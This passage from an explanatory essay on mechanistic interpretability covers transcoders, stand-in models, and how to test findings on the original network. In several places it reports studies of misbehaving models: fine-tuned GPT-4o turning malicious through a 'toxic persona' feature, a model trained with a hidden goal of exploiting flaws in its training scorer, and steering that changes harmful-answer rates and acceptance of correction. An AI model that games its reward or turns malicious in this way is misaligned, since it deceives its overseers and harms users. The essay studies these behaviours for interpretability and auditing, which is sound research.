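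But there are clear counterexamples. Ferrando and colleagues used features from autoencoders trained on Gemma's base model to make its chat model decline questions. Fine-tuning had apparently repurposed an existing representation of familiarity.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) report a similar case in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about one subject, such as car maintenance, can make it malicious on others. When asked for quick ways to make money, one such model suggested robbing a bank. The researchers searched 2.1 million features from an autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's pretraining data for those that had become more active after fine-tuning. Strengthening one of these, a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o malicious, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less so. Malicious characters are common in ordinary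 text, which probably explains why the autoencoder learned this feature before any fine-tuning.

A behaviour's rarity is therefore a poor guide to whether its features survive. A feature can survive if fine-tuning reuses a concept that ordinary text already contains. But a base model's transcoder can't contain a new connection between old concepts, because the strength of a connection within it depends on encoder and decoder vectors that were fixed before fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that safety training works largely by making such connections, linking many separate concepts of harm to a general feature for harmful requests. The autoencoders in the Gemma and GPT-4o studies contain no connections between layers, so their success doesn't show that a base model's transcoders would keep the connections that fine-tuning adds.

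One experiment recovered a connection of this kind. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model with a hidden goal of exploiting known flaws in the scoring system used to train it. They fitted a CLT to the fine-tuned model itself, using pretraining text that included documents describing the flaws, but no chats. One feature for these flaws was active in all 100 chats, but in only one of 100 cases when they removed the chat formatting. In the graphs, chat features activated features related to the flaws, and suppressing these made the model exploit the flaws less often. In one test, the probability that the model added an unwanted verse about the task to a poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

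This suggests that fitting a transcoder to the right model can matter more than training it on examples of the behaviour, at least when the training text describes the relevant concept. But this is a single case, and the study, like the Gemma and GPT-4o studies, tests features by changing them inside the original model. None of the three studies shows that a stand-in built from those features alone would decline a question, turn malicious or pursue the hidden goal.

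## Confirming a finding on the original model

A finding from a stand-in is a prediction about the original model. Researchers can test it by running the original, even if they haven't shown that the stand-in is faithful overall.

### Stating a prediction that can fail

A testable prediction names the part of the model to change, the kind of change, the prompts, and the size of the expected effect. The claim "This feature makes the model hedge" is too vague to test, but one could test whether setting the feature to zero at the last word of 200 listed prompts lowers the probability of "perhaps" by at least a third.

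The accuracy of an attribution estimate can depend heavily on the kind of change it assumes. *FlyHack* (2026) tested attribution methods on models of the fly's visual system, where researchers could measure the effect of altering every connection. They replaced connections with their average values and compared the measured effects with estimates from a form of attribution patching. The rank correlation was 0.126 when the estimates assumed that connections would be set to zero, and 0.872 when they assumed that connections would be replaced with their averages.

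He and colleagues suggest running a small pilot to estimate how many trials are needed to test a claim, then registering the claim and that number before the test, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote down decision rules before each step and listed every later change. Readers can therefore see that no group of neurons met the first threshold and that Yavuz replaced it with a more lenient one.

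### Making the change in the original

Each neuron in a retrained variant started as the neuron in the same position in the original model, so researchers can change that neuron in both. A transcoder feature has no corresponding neuron in the original, so researchers instead add a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the original MLP layer's output, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with their refusal feature.

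A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so researchers risk counting its effect twice. If they add its vector at layer 2, the original model's layer 3 may respond as the feature's layer-3 vector already describes. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by computing the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and holding them fixed while the model runs through that range. Later layers then respond freely. Fixing the outputs also removes any knock-on effects inside the range, so the result depends on where the range ends. Researchers should therefore choose the range before the test.

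Researchers should also run the test twice, once with attention patterns and normalisation frozen and once with both free to change. The frozen run tests the graph under the assumptions used to build it. If the effect appears in that run but not in the free one, the graph's arrow may be correct under those assumptions but still misleading about what the original model does.

### Random and matched controls

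Almost any large disturbance can change a model's answer, so researchers compare the effect of changing the chosen units with the effect of changing the same number of random units in the same layers by the same amount. *Prune to Probe* (2026), a study of when reasoning models can stop early, rejects a case if the random changes also have a substantial effect, even when the chosen units have a much larger one. When a model is that easily disturbed, the larger effect doesn't show that the chosen units do anything specific.

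Passing this control is still weak evidence. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for choosing the right capital city from two options. Setting them to zero cut the right answer's lead in logits by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The result held for rephrased questions and for new ones. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the answers stayed the same. The activations were nearly constant across questions. The model's performance depended on the neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city, as a circuit for recalling capitals would.

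A matched control of this kind uses activations from a prompt that differs from the original only in the property the claim is about. For a refusal feature, that could be a harmless request that otherwise matches the harmful one in wording and format. Researchers should also swap in values from a second harmful request. If the feature represents harm in general, this swap should have little effect.

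Random units are also an easy baseline to beat because nobody searched for them, whereas a search through thousands of features will find some that affect the outcome by chance. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) therefore recommends a control that goes through the same pipeline with the identity of the variable removed. For example, one could shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless", repeat the whole search, and measure how strongly the best features from the shuffled data affect refusal.

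### Repeating the test on new prompts

Yavuz's second experiment tested a finding on two-step questions. Answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", for example, requires identifying first Simba and then Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is into the run on the full question. In 26 of 32 such cases across three small models, the model then began its answer with the intermediate step ("Simba"). Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

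The neurons selected for one question worked almost equally well on rephrasings of it. On other two-step questions, their typical effect was at most 18% of the effect needed to change the answer, compared with over 150% on the original question. The results support a claim about how each model answers one question, but not about two-step reasoning in general.

Failure on new prompts doesn't always refute the first result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used the task of working out which of two people receives something. In all three models tested, circuits found on prompts with names didn't transfer to prompts with letters in place of the names, or the other way round. The original models may well use partly different mechanisms for the two versions. If so, each circuit is right for its own prompts.

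### What a success leaves open

A successful intervention shows that the changed units can affect the behaviour, but not that all of them are needed or that no other units could have the same effect. When Yavuz tested every subset of the 12 neurons, a few neurons were usually enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

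Intervening on a group of features can also give the predicted result when the detailed circuit is wrong. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates feature B, which promotes "Sorry", but in the original model A promotes "Sorry" directly, and B responds to A without affecting the answer. Suppressing both features, or A alone, makes "Sorry" less likely, as the graph predicts. Researchers can tell the two circuits apart by suppressing A while holding B at its normal activation. If A worked through B, "Sorry" would stay as likely as before, but here it becomes less likely.

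Few published tests are this specific. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" because they usually changed several features together and checked only the direction of the effects. Their graphs imply a prediction for every feature at every layer, and most remain untested.

### Does a finding have to transfer?

Heimersheim proposes that interpretability researchers adopt the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 as their standard test subject in place of the original. He wanted a full account of any capable language model, so he doesn't need his findings to transfer. Insights that carry over to larger models with LayerNorm would be "a bonus".

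This is a sound defence of basic research, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to judge a particular product, and Heimersheim doesn't expect developers to remove LayerNorm from production models. Even a complete account of his model would omit confidence neurons, which work in several ordinary models. The best reply is that methods developed on an easier model may work on harder ones even if the findings don't carry over. Some findings may carry over too. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used scores from smaller Llama 3 models to predict which parts of larger ones matter for subtraction. The predicted circuits reproduced the larger models' behaviour about as well as circuits found directly. This shows that a smaller model can help predict which parts of a larger one to examine, but it doesn't show that those parts compute the same thing in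 both.

Ameisen and colleagues want to understand the original model, so they treat attribution graphs as hypotheses to test on it. An imperfect stand-in is then acceptable, because wrong hypotheses should fail. But this approach can only catch mechanisms that the stand-in wrongly suggests. If the transcoder misses a mechanism, as with the disguised malware request, the researchers have no hypothesis about it to test.

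*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) goes further and raises a philosophical objection. It compares a replacement model to a model organism, such as a mouse studied to learn about people. Using either one means assuming that it resembles what it stands for. Researchers judge a transcoder's likeness by its outputs, but as with the two sorting algorithms, matching outputs can't show that the readable parts of the stand-in correspond to anything in the original.

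The argument is right about outputs, but it describes the evidence for transcoders too narrowly. Training also makes transcoders match the original model's MLP outputs layer by layer, and perturbation tests compare the two models' internal responses. He and colleagues built pairs of systems that no behavioural test at a given delay could tell apart, but a single internal recording could. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that a sharp contrast between behaviour and mechanism is misleading, because researchers often learn what a component does by changing it and watching the behaviour.

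Šekrst and Geld accept part of this reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, answers "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku itself answered "Sacramento". Because the effect appeared in the original model, the check was partly independent of the transcoder. Šekrst and Geld argue that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features still belong to the transcoder. They are right that Haiku's answer doesn't prove Haiku divides up the computation the way the transcoder does. Still, researchers can repeat almost any experiment on the original network, whereas biologists can't do to people what they do to mice.

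The most sceptical position is that no explanation short enough to understand could be faithful to a large model. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that a model's weights can fill terabytes, while a person can grasp perhaps a paragraph at a time. If a paragraph captured what the model does, a far smaller model should have been enough. A short explanation therefore has to leave something out, and the essay argues that it leaves out the unusual cases in which risks often arise. It cites, for example, a months-long study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The study found components for a single task, but they performed worse when the format changed slightly.

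One answer to the sceptics is that the stand-ins are themselves large. Haiku's cross-layer transcoder has 30 million features, and GPT-2 without LayerNorm is as large as GPT-2. Only the final explanation is short, and it usually covers one behaviour on a limited set of prompts, so it doesn't have to compress the whole model. This answer works for narrow claims that researchers have tested on the original model, but not for a guarantee that a model will never deceive anyone, because that would have to cover exactly the unusual cases the sceptics have in mind.

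### Repairing a stand-in

If a check fails because the stand-in's outputs are wrong, more training may help. If its outputs are right but a prediction about the original fails, the stand-in probably uses a different mechanism, and training it further on outputs could hide the difference.

The most obvious way to fix a stand-in's wrong outputs is to train it on data that contains the behaviour. Training on chat data helped with Gemma's refusal direction. But Haiku's transcoder failed on the disguised request even though its training included fine-tuning data, so adding some examples of a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the stand-in will handle unusual forms of it.

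Researchers can also train the stand-in to match the original's output probabilities. This lowered the KL divergence of both the GPT-2 transcoder and the pruned neurons of Shabalin and Piotrowski, but it did not improve the transcoder's graphs. Replacing fewer layers gives errors less chance to build up, but the layers left in place are as hard to interpret as before. If refusal depends mainly on those layers, the stand-in will refuse correctly, but researchers will learn little about why.

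Supervised Transcoder Replacement, which Yu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, adds training terms for named behaviours. It produced the single-layer stand-ins whose refusals they measured. They trained each transcoder together with a temporary steering vector that pushed the model towards accepting correction. The loss had three parts:

loss = target loss + KL(original ‖ steered stand-in) + KL(original ‖ unsteered stand-in)

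The target loss is low when the steered stand-in is more likely to accept correction than to reject it. The second term penalises the steered stand-in for departing from the original's usual answers to harmful requests. The third keeps the unsteered stand-in close to the original on correction questions, harmful requests and general text. After training, Yu and colleagues discarded the temporary vector and fitted new ones with standard steering methods.

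One of these methods computes the vector from the average difference between activations on two kinds of answer. These are the percentages of harmful answers under such steering, on requests from collections not used in training:

| Model | Original, steered | Stand-in, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.8 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.8 | 12.3 |

Steering still worked for its intended purpose. The stand-ins' preference for accepting correction was at most one percentage point lower than the steered originals', and in Gemma-3-12B it was higher. When the steering method already protected against harmful answers, the stand-in brought no clear benefit on Llama.

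These results show that training can preserve a named behaviour on new prompts. The stand-in responds to steering so differently from the original because the second loss term penalises it for giving the extra harmful answers that the original gives. Someone who wants a faithful stand-in should compare the two models under the same steering.

The third term also didn't fully preserve the original models' behaviour. Even without steering, the stand-ins preferred to accept correction 1.4 to 5.0 percentage points more often than the originals. Training had strengthened the target behaviour, so a researcher who studied it in the stand-ins would overestimate how readily the originals accept correction.

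### Passing the test by another route

A stand-in trained to pass a test may learn to pass it through a mechanism unrelated to the original's. Suppose a transcoder has stopped refusing harmful requests, so researchers add 1,000 such requests to its training data. The transcoder could learn one feature that detects their typical wording and directly produces the start of a refusal. Its refusal rate would then match the original's, but the attribution graph would show a simple refusal circuit that the original lacks.

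Other repairs carry the same risk. Without the bridging loss, for example, the adapters in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* passed a test of their internal vectors but did worse in mixed models. Matching the Jacobian would guard against some of these shortcuts, though it covers only small changes.

Researchers should keep one kind of test, as well as some prompts, out of the stand-in's training. If they trained it on outputs, they can test it with interventions. If they trained it to respond correctly to small perturbations, they can test it by switching whole features off. If they use a failed test to decide how to repair the stand-in, they need a new test afterwards, because the old one has become part of the training process.

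### A worked case, from claim to verdict

In an invented example, a researcher studies the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Medium and compares prompts such as "The company has reportedly agreed to buy" with versions that use "officially" instead. The model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens after "reportedly", which raises entropy by 0.30 nats. She finds five neurons in layer 18 that respond to words like "reportedly". Setting their activations to the values from the "officially" version removes 0.24 of the 0.30 nats.

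She can claim that the five neurons cause most of the extra uncertainty in the LayerNorm-free model on these prompts, but she can't yet claim anything about GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using their models as proxies, because the internals are similar but not identical.

She then writes down a prediction. On 200 new pairs of prompts, the same swap in the original will lower entropy by at least 0.12 nats, half the effect in the stand-in, and by at least three times as much as either of two control swaps. One control uses random neurons, and the other uses neurons that also respond to reporting words but that she did not select. LayerNorm and attention are free to respond. She runs the vanilla control too, and adds a swap of the three main confidence neurons. These are the results in nats:

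| Measurement | LayerNorm removed | Vanilla control | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra entropy after a reporting word | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Fall after swapping the five neurons | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Fall after swapping five random neurons in the layer | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fall after swapping five others that respond to reporting words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Fall after swapping three confidence neurons | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

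The prediction narrowly succeeds, so she can claim that the five neurons contribute to the original's uncertainty after reporting words. But they account for only 26% of the extra entropy in the original, compared with 79% in the stand-in, so she can't claim to have found GPT-2's main hedging mechanism. The vanilla control behaves much like the original, so ordinary fine-tuning explains little of the difference. The confidence neurons matter more than her five in the original but have no effect in the stand-in. Fine-tuning without LayerNorm may have strengthened the five neurons to make up for the loss of the confidence neurons' effect, but the table can't show whether it did.

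Next she tests the detailed circuit. In the stand-in, an earlier attention head seemed to detect the reporting word and activate the five neurons. Swapping the head's output in the original model lowers entropy by 0.16 nats. If the head worked only through the five neurons, holding them at their normal activations should prevent this drop, but entropy still falls by 0.11 nats. Both the head and the neurons matter in the original, but most of the head's effect doesn't go through these neurons, so she has to withdraw the claim that it does.

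Finally, she tries words that express uncertainty about amounts, such as "roughly". Swapping the five neurons after these words lowers entropy by only 0.01 nats, so the claim must be limited to reporting words. She concludes that five neurons in layer 18 produce about a quarter of GPT-2 Medium's extra uncertainty after reporting words, that confidence neurons produce more, and that the route from the reporting word to the output is still mostly unknown.
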